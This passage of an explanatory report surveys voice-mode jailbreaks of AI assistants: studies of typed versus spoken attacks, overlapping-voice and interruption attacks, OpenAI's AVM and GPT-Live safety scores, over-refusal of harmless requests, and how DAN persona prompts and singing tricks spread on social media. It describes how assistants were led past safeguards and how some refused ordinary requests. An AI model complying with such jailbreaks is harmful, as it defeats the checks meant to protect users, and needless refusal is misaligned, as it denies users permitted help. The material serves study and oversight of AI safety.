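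The grading is another weak point. Chiu and colleagues had Gemini compare its own answers with Google's policy because there were so many replies. Gemini might miss the same harm when grading that it missed when answering, which would make the reported rate too low, or it might flag an answer that merely mentions crime, which would make the rate too high. One success shown in the paper is another film-style bank robbery, introduced with a disclaimer that it was purely fictional.

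### The same requests, typed and spoken

Three studies from early 2026 come closer to a clean comparison. All three used commercial models outside their consumer apps.

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took a known typed jailbreak that nests a request inside a story and had a synthetic voice read it aloud. It tested this on models including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o Realtime, which OpenAI sold to developers for live conversation. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with three other typed methods on a preview version of GPT-4o with audio. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was as help with the forbidden task, so an average of 0.75 doesn't mean 75 percent of attempts succeeded. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made harmful requests with and without jailbreaks and counted refusals.

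| Study | Model | Kind of request | Typed | Spoken | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o Realtime | Nested story | 44% | 48–49% | ASR |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Nested story | 86% | 84–88% | ASR |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o audio preview | Persuasion | 0.75 | 0.74 | Harm score |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o audio preview | Machine-found strategies | 0.75 | 0.62 | Harm score |
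| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o audio preview | Heavily formatted text | 0.80 | 0.69 | Harm score |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Plain harmful request | 82.5% | 92.1% | Refusals |

Yu and colleagues' results appear as ranges because their paper gives two figures for the same neutral voice. For Gemini, one figure is lower than the result for typed prompts and the other is higher.

Speaking a request in an ordinary voice made little consistent difference. It helped the attacker slightly against GPT-4o Realtime, weakened two of the three methods against the GPT-4o preview, and made Gemini 3 Pro refuse more often. The phrasing of the request mattered far more. In Chen and colleagues' test, a plain typed request scored 0.06 and a persuasive one 0.75. The old VoiceJailbreak stories also scored 0.06 on the same model, which is consistent with the high refusal rates in *AHELM*.

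Escalating requests over several turns weakened refusals in both text and speech. When Wang and colleagues tried this, most models refused fewer than 15 percent of the typed requests. Spoken attacks reduced refusals less, perhaps because the models tended to give longer and more detailed answers to typed requests and fell back on short refusals in audio.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why typed jailbreaks still work when read aloud. A speech-to-speech model converts both text and sound into internal patterns of numbers, and its developers train it to produce similar patterns for a sentence whether it is typed or spoken, because otherwise it would understand speech poorly. If a spoken jailbreak produces nearly the same pattern as the typed one, the model should respond to both in nearly the same way.

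The probability of an unsafe reply can differ between spoken and typed prompts by at most √(δ/2), where δ is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the spoken and typed patterns, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model whose internals anyone can inspect, the estimated divergence for the persuasion prompts was 0.02. The limit is therefore √0.01, or 0.10, and the measured harm scores differed by 0.09. For the heavily formatted prompts, the estimate was 3.33. This puts the limit above 1, which is uninformative, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Those prompts lost much of their effect when spoken, presumably because a voice can't convey the layout.

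The researchers couldn't look inside OpenAI's model, so this explanation is plausible for GPT-4o but hasn't been directly measured. Refusals learned from text should also carry over to speech by the same mechanism.

These results differ from those of the VoiceJailbreak study, in which typed jailbreaks failed almost completely when spoken. Any of three differences between the studies could explain the gap, but nobody has tested them separately. First, Shen's team used five well-known prompts, which OpenAI may have learned to recognize, whereas Chen's team used methods that generate a new prompt for each request. Second, Chen's team submitted complete recordings, so no pause could cut a prompt short. Third, Shen's attempts had to get past whatever safeguards the ChatGPT app had.

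A model might also be more compliant when it replies aloud than when it replies in text. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, using gpt-realtime, another live OpenAI model for developers. They played it 38 scripted conversations that ended with a distressed user asking it to act as a therapist or a constant companion. It accepted in 58 percent of cases when it answered aloud and 63 percent when it answered in text, a difference easily explained by chance. The study didn't test jailbreaks, but it found no sign that speaking made the model more compliant.

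### Tone, overlapping voices and interruptions

Because an ordinary computer voice reading a prompt leaves out much of what a live speaker can do, Yu and colleagues also tried five styles of delivery, including commanding and playful. Averaged over three sets of requests, their story jailbreak succeeded on GPT-4o Realtime 48 percent of the time in a neutral voice and 54 to 57 percent in the five styles. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded 87 percent of the time in the neutral voice and 85 to 89 percent in the five styles.

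The headline comparison appears to show a larger effect. On one set of requests, GPT-4o Realtime complied with 40 percent when they were typed and 67 percent when they were spoken. The spoken figure takes the best result from five speaking styles, while the typed prompt had only one version. The neutral voice alone reached 47 percent. A real attacker could also try five tones, so the 67 percent figure is still useful, but it combines the effect of speech with the effect of extra tries. When people recorded 20 of the prompts, GPT-4o complied with 10 typed versions, 9 plainly spoken ones and 11 in a commanding tone.

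*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a larger effect of tone than Yu's team found. An emotionally delivered attack succeeded against GPT-4o 15 times in 95 (about 16 percent), compared with about 2 percent for control recordings of the same words. When Yu's team made plain forbidden requests in an urgent voice, the success rate on GPT-4o Realtime rose only from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. The studies used different recordings and prompts, so tone may matter only in certain combinations of the two.

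Two voices at once can cause a failure that has no direct equivalent in typed chat. Wang and colleagues played an unsafe instruction in the background while another voice made a harmless request. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes complied, and 62 percent of its unsafe replies involved instructions it had handled safely when given them alone. For GPT-4o's audio model, the share was 67 percent. These are percentages of unsafe replies, so they don't show how often the attack worked.

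The same team used a child's voice to request help with things a child shouldn't do alone, such as using a power drill. GPT-4o's audio model answered every time as if an adult had asked. Gemini 3 Pro took the speaker's age into account in about 40 percent of cases, while the best text model did so in more than 90 percent when told in writing that the speaker was a child. These requests weren't attempts to bypass a safeguard, but the results give parents reason not to rely on a voice assistant to notice who is talking.

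Full-duplex models can also be interrupted while they speak. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) played a fixed jailbreak phrase to four open-source full-duplex models at different moments. With a one-second delay, the attack success rate on PersonaPlex rose from 6.5 to 40.3 percent. On a second set of requests, not used to choose the phrase, it raised the rate by 14.7 percentage points with a half-second delay. Another model became safer under some of the interruptions. The researchers tested no commercial products, so it is unknown whether GPT-Live shares the weakness.

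### From the developer interface to the app

Researchers favor developer interfaces because they can submit thousands of recordings automatically, while Shen's team had to play each one to a phone. But a developer interface may lack the app's safeguards. AVM had its own system prompt and filters, so a request that succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime could have failed in ChatGPT even if the underlying models were nearly the same.

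Most of these studies also supplied clean digital audio, whereas a phone's microphone picks up a voice from across a room. In a small pilot, *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* found that attacks played through the air still worked, but less often than the same recordings submitted directly.

A model can respond less safely in its voice app than through the developer interface. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok in July 2026 with a message in which an upset, crying speaker described an injury after a fight. They sent it to each model 30 times through each of the voice app, the text app and the developer interface. Every model urged medical care in every reply through the developer interface and the text app. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini each did so in 25 of 30 replies, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10.

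The voice apps did better, however, at checking whether the user was safe. Their replies included this question 22 times for Claude, 15 for GPT, 8 for Gemini and 4 for Grok, while no reply through the developer interface included it.

Lee and colleagues compared apps with developer interfaces but did not test jailbreaks, and they can't say how much of the difference comes from the app itself. The apps and developer interfaces ran different models. Claude's developer interface couldn't accept audio, so it received a transcript with notes on the sound, and the GPT app tests used a part of ChatGPT meant for work tasks. But someone using an app faces all of these differences at once, so an attack success rate measured on a developer interface could be too high or too low for the product on their phone.

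## What developers disclosed and changed

Unlike outside researchers, a company that runs a voice app can play thousands of recordings to the finished product, switch safeguards off one at a time, and compare the results with real conversations. It also decides which results to publish. OpenAI published results in August 2024, nine days after it opened AVM to the first subscribers, and again in July 2026 with GPT-Live.

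### How OpenAI tested AVM

Between early March and late June 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers tried to make GPT-4o misbehave. According to OpenAI, they spoke 45 languages between them. In the first phase, ten people tested unfinished versions of the model, one request and one reply at a time. Groups of 30 and then 65 held longer conversations, still in an internal tool. Testers did not talk to the model live until the last phase, when 65 of them used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app.

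OpenAI turned some of the testers' findings into repeatable tests. It also had Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, read existing written safety tests to the model. Unless a test concerned the sound itself, such as whether the model had copied someone's voice, OpenAI graded only the words of the reply, which don't show whether the model spoke, sang or moaned them. OpenAI also acknowledged that synthetic speech might miss differences in tone, background noise and people talking over one another, all of which were probably present in the "Eleanor Rigby" duet.

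On these tests, the model avoided unsafe replies to 95 percent of written requests and 93 percent of spoken ones. In 2026, researchers found similarly small differences between typed and spoken requests.

Some weaknesses had no finished safeguard at launch. Red teamers could get the model to repeat false information aloud and produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI already knew the model did this in text, but the red teamers worried that a voice, especially an emotional one, would make falsehoods more convincing. In a separate persuasion study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. AI audio clips shifted their opinions 78 percent as much as clips recorded by a human, and AI conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero.

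Those results suggest that the voice was no more persuasive than a person, which is fairly weak reassurance about a product that can talk to millions of people at once. In 2026, NewsGuard's testers could still get ChatGPT's voice mode to repeat false claims.

### What OpenAI promised before the songs appeared

OpenAI announced the new voice mode in May 2024, postponed it in June to work on safety, and widened the release in September. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users* (2024) reported the company's assurances at the time of the wider release. OpenAI said the mode would not be able to impersonate how other people speak, and that new filters would help it spot and refuse some requests for music or other copyrighted audio.

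The recordings of "Eleanor Rigby" and "WAP" reached the press within days. They didn't break OpenAI's promise about music, which was only to catch some requests. Its promise about impersonation was much stronger, but its published safeguard didn't fully support it. The classifier that enforced the preset voices could catch a copied voice, but not a preset voice imitating someone's rhythm, accent or mannerisms. Pliny's "WAP" clip may have broken the impersonation promise in this way.

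Most of the other filters worked from transcripts, which don't record whether a line was sung, so stopping songs depended on the instruction not to sing and on the music filter. An unaccompanied voice that shifts from shouting to singing may be harder for such a filter to detect than a backing track, but OpenAI hasn't explained why the songs got through.

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would track how well its copyright measures worked and refine them. The card for GPT-Live, AVM's successor, has no score for music, copyright or impersonation, so it can't show whether AVM's best-known failures became rarer in GPT-Live.

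### Checks during a GPT-Live call

For Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI mostly described safeguards that blocked a reply. GPT-Live's safeguards have a wider range of responses, from steering the model toward a safer answer to ending the call. They check both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. OpenAI says it designed them to be on par with those for its text models and added some specifically for voice.

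Developers can act on weaker evidence if their systems can do more than block. For example, most callers who ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident. Hanging up on them would be absurd, but the system could steer the model toward safety advice and away from quantities. If a caller then asks how to fill a room with the gas, there are better grounds for ending the call. If the system could only block, the developer would have to either interrupt the first question or risk answering the second.

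OpenAI added automated monitors for biological and chemical dangers. They can interrupt and end a call, and can also "degrade user experience for repeated abuse", a phrase OpenAI doesn't explain. At launch, GPT-Live itself couldn't run code, which limited its usefulness for hacking.

Other changes concern users who are at risk themselves. OpenAI adapted its support for people who mention self-harm, including the offer of a crisis helpline, to spoken conversations, IT Brief UK reported. Parents can turn voice off for a teenager. If they leave it on, the system notifies them when it detects that the teenager is pushing the conversation toward self-harm, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. A refusal alone isn't enough in these cases, because a teenager who gets a safe answer may still be in danger after the call. The notifications work only for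 families who have linked their accounts.

Red teamers tested GPT-Live before it had any safety training, then in two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. Their attacks included childlike voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI says the early rounds led it to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and that the model already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. It calls the resulting fixes "robust" but doesn't give the attacks' success rate or say how many people took part, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

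### The two sets of scores

The card's first table is based on real conversations. OpenAI took audio from users who had agreed to share it, removed personal details, and transcribed it. It then generated a reply from each model and graded it for safety. The description doesn't make clear whether the models received the original audio or only the transcript. If they received only the transcript, the test gives little evidence about how they handle tone, noise or interruptions.

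OpenAI doesn't define the voice scores in the card. For its text models, it uses "not_unsafe", the share of replies that another AI model grades as containing nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. The voice scores presumably work much the same way, with 1.00 as a perfect result.

| Real conversations | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
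| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Illicit behavior is the category closest to the dangerous instructions people usually worry about with jailbreaks. AVM scored 0.74, or about 26 unsafe replies per 100 test prompts, and GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97, or about 3. The smaller models, including the default for free users, went from 40 unsafe replies per 100 to 6. Free users therefore got the larger absolute improvement, but their model still failed twice as often as the one for paying subscribers.

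For the second table, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its own safety policies and converted them into speech.

| Synthetic prompts | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Sexual | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
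| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Here the new models did better in every category. OpenAI cautions that good results on clear, deliberately constructed requests "may not translate to production behavior". Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users persistently steer the model toward unsafe replies. Smith's exchange with AVM, which produced a song, and the PIRG researchers' exchange with a teddy bear, which produced sexual content, were much closer to these conversations. The first table is therefore the better guide to jailbreaks, even though it shows smaller improvements.

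Neither table gives a success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't separate people trying to defeat a safeguard from people asking a risky question in good faith. It also doesn't say whether the scores account for the checks that can interrupt a reply. If they don't, listeners might never hear some of the 3 remaining failures per 100 in full.

### A test built from the old model's mistakes

OpenAI built each category of the first test around cases where AVM had not been giving ideal replies. This is a sensible way to check whether a new model has fixed known problems, but it favors the new model in a comparison.

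Suppose an old model and a new one each give a bad reply in 50 of the same 1,000 conversations, but never in the same conversation. They are equally safe. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 50 failures and both models repeat their earlier replies, the old model scores 0 and the new one 100 percent. A test built from the new model's failures would reverse the scores. GPT-Live-1's weak spots were unknown before its release, so OpenAI couldn't have included conversations in which ordinary use had exposed them.

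OpenAI's test was less lopsided than this. AVM scored 0.96 on sexual content, so the test must contain many prompts that it handled acceptably. One reason may be that a reply can be imperfect without being unsafe. OpenAI also used the latest version of AVM for the comparison, which may have corrected some of the original mistakes. The AVM scores therefore don't describe the version that sang in September 2024.

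Selection is also unlikely to explain all of the improvement on illicit behavior. OpenAI chose the prompts for mental health and personal data in the same way, yet GPT-Live-1 did no better than AVM on either. Much of the improvement is probably real, but it does not show that GPT-Live-1 is almost nine times as safe in ordinary use. A fairer comparison would test both models on a random sample of conversations, or add cases in which GPT-Live-1 failed after its release.

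### The drop on emotional reliance

GPT-Live-1 scored lower than AVM in one category of the first test, emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It scored 0.82 compared with AVM's 0.88, which means 18 failures per 100 instead of 12. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it isn't statistically significant.

Whether a drop of that size is significant depends on the number of prompts, which the card omits. If each model answered n prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

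√((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n)

With 250 prompts, the standard error is about 0.032. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change would run from a drop of 12 points to essentially no change, just missing significance. With 400 prompts, the result would have been significant. If OpenAI used the usual 5 percent threshold, its statement implies that the test had a few hundred prompts at most. A test of that size can't rule out a real decline, and the best estimate of the change is still a drop of six points.

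The drop is harder to dismiss because OpenAI built the test around AVM's mistakes, which should have favored GPT-Live-1. On the synthetic prompts, by contrast, the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The model may have learned to recognize obvious cases, such as a user asking it to replace all their friends, but not attachment that grows over many ordinary conversations.

Users can become emotionally attached to a voice assistant without jailbreaking it. OpenAI noticed this risk in 2024, when early testers of GPT-4o used phrases such as "This is our last day together", and said it would study it further. Two years later it released a model that sounds more human, whose score for emotional reliance was no better and possibly worse. Thurrott reported that OpenAI also promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term after the launch.

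### From test scores to real use

Estimating how often GPT-Live gives unsafe replies requires knowing how often people raise each risky subject and how often the model then fails. The test gives only a rough figure for the failure rate, and only for hard cases. OpenAI explains in its card for GPT-5.1, a text model, that live measurements can show how common a risk is among users, whereas prepared tests focus on conversations closer to a "worst case", often very long ones that already contain bad replies from earlier models.

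OpenAI has published estimates from live use of ChatGPT as a whole. It says about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Another 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. These figures count users who may be at risk and don't measure how often the model answered them badly. If the second rate also held for the 150 million people who speak to ChatGPT each week, about 225,000 of them would show heightened attachment. The rate for voice could well differ, for instance because a human-sounding voice may encourage attachment.

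An October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced failures more in testing than in real traffic. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 27 to 92 percent, Windows Central reported, which means that failures fell by 89 percent. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that the update reduced the rate of substandard replies in such conversations by 65 percent.

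GPT-Live-1's failures on illicit behavior fell from 26 to 3, a reduction of 88 percent. The GPT-5 figures concern a different subject and typed conversations, so they can't be used to adjust the voice figure. But they make it reasonable to expect a smaller improvement among real callers than the card's first table suggests.

The July figures also apply only to the models that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, which began reaching users in October 2026. An updated model can score better in one category and worse in another, as GPT-Live-1 did, so GPT-Live-1.1 may score differently.

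### Penalties, watermarks and other companies' disclosures

OpenAI's usage policies forbid users to circumvent its safeguards in ChatGPT or the API, so tricking AVM into singing even a harmless lullaby breaks the rules. OpenAI says it monitors for violations and acts on them, and for GPT-Live it again mentions measures against individual accounts. Neither card reports how many accounts the company has restricted or closed over spoken conversations.

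The best-known people and companies OpenAI penalized had built products with its models, such as the maker of the voice-controlled sentry gun and the toy company FoloToy. Outsiders could see these products, so they could also see that OpenAI had acted. A warning to an ordinary subscriber becomes public only if the subscriber complains about it.

Human review seems unlikely to catch most voice jailbreaks. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. If that is true of text, a prank that gets a voice assistant to sing a rude song is presumably a low priority. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on automated checks, and mistakes in those checks affect more people.

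On July 31, 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark, to supported audio from ChatGPT's voice feature and introduced a public tool for detecting it. A viewer with a suitable file could use the tool to check whether GPT-Live generated the voice in a shocking clip. The watermark can't reveal what the user typed beforehand or which refusals the user cut out. Many clips are also recorded on a second phone held near the first, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the watermark survives re-recording.

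Much of what the public knows about Google's and xAI's voice safeguards comes from incidents, such as the planted messages that hijacked Gemini's assistant and the exposure of Grok's character instructions. A listener can often tell from Grok's instructions whether xAI intended a character to be abusive, but not how often Kids Mode fails. OpenAI's tables show how often its models failed a difficult test, but the public's only source for AVM's exact instructions is Pliny's leak. A parent choosing between Grok's voice mode and AVM would want both the instructions and the failure rates from each company.

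### The cost of false alarms

Stricter checks would probably have stopped some of the recordings that embarrassed OpenAI. They would also have interrupted more people who had done nothing wrong, and users were already complaining in 2024 that Advanced Voice Mode flagged harmless talk.

OpenAI's figures make these complaints more believable. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with harmless requests, the model wrongly refused 19 percent of the written ones and 18 percent of the spoken ones. Those requests may well have been harder than ordinary conversation, so the figures don't mean that AVM refused nearly a fifth of what people asked. But because the two rates were so close, the model's training probably doesn't explain why AVM seemed stricter than typed ChatGPT. The extra interruptions more likely came from the instructions and filters OpenAI had added for voice.

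OpenAI used a classifier to enforce the preset voices. In its English tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct. The 96 percent figure depends on how many real deviations the test contained, so it doesn't by itself show how often the classifier flagged a correct voice. If the test had 1,000 clips, half of them in a wrong voice, the classifier would have caught all 500 and wrongly flagged about 21 of the other 500, or 4.2 percent.

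The model rarely used the wrong voice in real use. If it did so in one clip out of 1,000, 100,000 clips would contain 100 deviations. At the same error rate, the classifier would catch all 100 but also flag about 4,200 normal clips, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false. OpenAI doesn't give the makeup of its test, and the true error rate may have been much lower. The example shows only that a classifier whose alarms are right 96 percent of the time in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in a product.

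OpenAI admitted that its system was disconnecting more conversations than necessary, especially in languages other than English. This is consistent with a user's report that Advanced Voice Mode had flagged ordinary German words. The problem barely shows in the published test, where 95 percent of the classifier's alarms were correct in other languages, compared with 96 percent in English.

A developer can sometimes reduce both improper answers and needless refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify a stranger by voice but still to recognize a famous quotation, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address. During development, correct refusals rose from 83 to 98 percent and correct answers rose from 70 to 83 percent. The model still refused needlessly 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for improper identifications. That balance may be reasonable for a privacy rule, because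 exposing a stranger's identity does more harm than failing to place a quotation, but it would be harder to defend for a ban on singing.

The GPT-Live card does not report how often the model refuses harmless requests, although OpenAI had published such a score for GPT-4o. A model that refused every request would score nearly perfectly on most of the illicit behavior prompts, and the tables would not show that it was useless. GPT-Live-1 clearly does not refuse everything, but part of its improvement could come from greater caution with harmless questions. Scores on a matching set of harmless spoken requests would show how large that part is.

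False alarms also do more harm in a spoken conversation than in a typed one. After a mistaken refusal in text, the user can reread the exchange and rephrase the question. In a live call, a mistaken interruption breaks the speaker's train of thought, and ending the call removes the chance to explain. This is a nuisance for someone practicing German, but it could feel like being hung up on to someone who has just found the courage to talk about self-harm. OpenAI reserves ending a call for higher-risk cases, which spares most users, but a person in crisis is more likely than most to trigger that check.

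## How voice jailbreak techniques spread online

In March 2024, four months before OpenAI first released AVM, TikTok users posted spoken conversations with a foul-mouthed, flirtatious ChatGPT that called itself DAN. The name stands for "Do Anything Now" and comes from a family of typed jailbreaks that Reddit users had shared for more than a year.

### The spoken DAN trend

Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Voice Chat Dan* traces the trend to March 20, when a TikTok user called stickbugss1 posted a conversation about "Mayo", a nickname DAN had given her. Two days later, another user posted a conversation with her own DAN. At a viewer's request, she asked it whether it knew Mayo, and it seemed to. At the end of the video, she revealed that she had told it to pretend. Viewers talked about DAN as one character, but each user had a separate copy with no information about the others.

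Commenters on the DAN clips wanted to know how to get their own, and by March 25 a TikTok account had posted a tutorial. The clips also reached X, where Justine Moore (venturetwins) shared one and wrote that teenage girls were using the DAN prompt in voice mode. A 17-year-old who made such videos also offered to teach viewers "how to train your DAN", according to The Daily Dot's *Just sad what digital does to people* (2024).

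The trend reached China through Lisa Li, a computer science student in California. Li first saw DAN on TikTok, according to the BBC report *Dan's the man* (Zhang, 2024). On March 31 she posted her own conversation on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform where she probably already had about 700,000 followers. Xie (2024), in *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?*, followed the account and read the comments. Li's video began with instructions for activating DAN. Her followers swapped prompts for making it swear and tips for getting ChatGPT accounts in China, where the service wasn't available. Some practiced English because DAN mostly spoke it. They also suggested scenes, such as a pretend breakup, and Li filmed six of their ideas.

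Some viewers succeeded in copying her. Two students in China told Zhang that they had started relationships with DAN after watching Li's videos. One was writing a love story with it and had reached chapter 19. The other had it play a gentle chief executive.

Li also posted on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and on Instagram, according to Ke's *This Chinese woman has fallen for an AI chatbot*. The press covered the story in the spring, sometimes without making clear that DAN was a jailbreak. In China Daily, Meng's *Social Media Digest* (2024) described DAN as a feature of the ChatGPT app. In the South China Morning Post, Jiang's *Chinese woman goes viral for falling in love with chatbot* called it a ChatGPT "service". A reader of either article could easily have mistaken DAN for a permitted persona like Grok's Sexy.

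The jailbreak didn't remove every limit. Li told Zhang that DAN stopped flirting when she tested it by saying she was 14. That is one user's report of one test, but it suggests some of the model's training still worked while it played the character.

OpenAI didn't answer the BBC's question about whether DAN showed that its safeguards were too weak. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone reported that the company had banned conversations with DAN, so users needed subtler language. *China's AI Boyfriends*, by Zhang and Lu, says some Chinese users blamed Li because they believed her interviews had led OpenAI to tighten its policies and had changed their own DANs' personalities. The timing doesn't prove this, because OpenAI also introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and a new model can respond differently to an old prompt.

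### Pasting text before a call

It isn't clear how most of these users set up their DANs. Know Your Meme mentions spoken instructions, while Moore described users taking an existing prompt into voice mode. A long prompt would have been much easier to paste than to speak. ChatGPT's voice feature was still a cascaded pipeline that turned speech into text, so a prompt pasted at the start of a chat could shape every spoken answer that followed. DAN's voice was usually Cove, a preset that any subscriber could choose without a jailbreak.

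This route may help explain why DAN worked for TikTok users in March when spoken versions of typed jailbreaks failed almost completely in the VoiceJailbreak study in May. Pasting a prompt avoids the early reply that a pause for breath can trigger when someone reads it aloud. The TikTok users also mostly wanted swearing and flirtation, whereas the researchers asked about fraud and physical harm. If OpenAI's safeguard recognized well-known prompts, a user could have reworded one until it worked.

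Users couldn't take this route in AVM at first. Tarantola, writing for Digital Trends, reported that early users couldn't apply custom instructions and that AVM couldn't draw on their typed chats. OpenAI had enabled custom instructions by the wide release, so users could paste in a persona before calling. But Learn Prompting's *How To Use ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode?* notes that they still couldn't resume a standard voice chat in AVM. Even after users could type a prompt and then start AVM in the same chat, AVM didn't work in custom GPTs, according to the forum thread *Advanced Voice Mode Limited*. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and can share by link. Had AVM worked in them, one person could have written a persona for everyone else to open and talk to.

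Combining pasted text with speech makes a voice jailbreak easier to copy exactly, if the person who posts the recording also posts the text. Without the text, a viewer may repeat every spoken line and still get a refusal. Pasting also helps the developer, because a classifier can check the text before the call begins, without delaying a live conversation.

### How the singing clips reached the press

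The AVM singing clips spread within days. The wide release began on Tuesday, September 24, 2024. Pliny posted the apparent system prompt on Wednesday, and Smith posted his duet on X on Thursday. By Friday, Ars Technica had interviewed Smith. Its article, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Man tricks OpenAI’s voice bot into duet of The Beatles’ “Eleanor Rigby”* (2024), described his method, so readers could try the game without having seen the video.

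Smith told Ars Technica that he hadn't been recording the first time. If so, AVM sang with him at least twice, which makes the clip look less like a fluke. He also said that he hadn't asked it to sing along. The reporters had also got a "perfect melodic rendition" of "Happy Birthday" from AVM "after some coaxing". They didn't describe the coaxing, so they may have copied Smith's game or used another method.

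Pliny posted his "WAP" clip on the same Friday, and Futurism covered both recordings the following week. Neither article gives view counts. A month later, Willison mentioned jailbreaking AVM into singing but didn't explain how, which suggests that he expected his readers to know it was possible, though it doesn't show how many of them had done it.

### Posts about unlocking Ani

On July 14, 2025, the day Musk announced Grok's companions, an X user posted a prompt that supposedly moved Ani to level 5 and into lingerie. The prompt was a short passage of romantic narration describing the change of clothes. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* records that on the same day another X user posted what they said were the character's instructions, and a third posted only a picture of the outfit. On July 15, Moore, who had helped bring DAN to X, posted a video of Ani speaking.

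These users were passing on tips for a game that xAI had designed, so the posts aren't evidence that a jailbreak spread, but they show how little time a developer has to react. DAN's first known TikTok clip and the tutorial were five days apart, while the claimed method for Ani appeared on launch day. Grok's users also had an easier task, because the hidden outfit was the same for everyone and a viewer could see immediately whether the tip had worked.

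### What a listener can copy

Pliny's typed jailbreaks spread easily because people could copy the text. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and by 2:29 p.m. he had posted a prompt that broke its safeguards. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. His "WAP" recording four months later did not give listeners a prompt they could reuse.

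Even an exact copy of a prompt may not produce the same reply, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. But the user knows the input was right. Someone who copies Smith has to reconstruct a scene and a sequence of turns. They will play different songs in a different room, and if AVM refuses, they can't easily tell which difference mattered.

Li's DAN was also hard to copy because it had changed over time. In her first video, it told her that it was only a program and that she shouldn't expect a dinner date. Jiang reports that over the following weeks its conversation became more sensual and it stopped reminding her that it had no body. A follower who pasted Li's opening prompt would have started with the first day's DAN. One follower complained in the comments that she had tried many prompts and none made DAN talk dirty unless she asked.

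### Views are not copies

| Post | Platform and date | Recorded attention |
|---|---|---|
| "Mayo" conversation with DAN | TikTok, March 20, 2024 | 5.7 million views in 10 days |
| DAN tutorial | TikTok, March 25, 2024 | 320,000 views in a week |
| Li's first DAN video | Xiaohongshu, March 31, 2024 | 152,000 likes and 9,209 comments in four months |
| Prompt for Ani's level 5 | X, July 14, 2025 | 200,000 views and 800 bookmarks in a day |
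| Picture of Ani's outfit | X, July 14, 2025 | 84,000 likes in a day |
| Video of Ani speaking | X, July 15, 2025 | 928,000 views in 11 hours |

Xie recorded the figures for Li's video, and Know Your Meme the rest. The figures cover different periods, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the two posts that taught a method drew much less attention than the most popular recordings.

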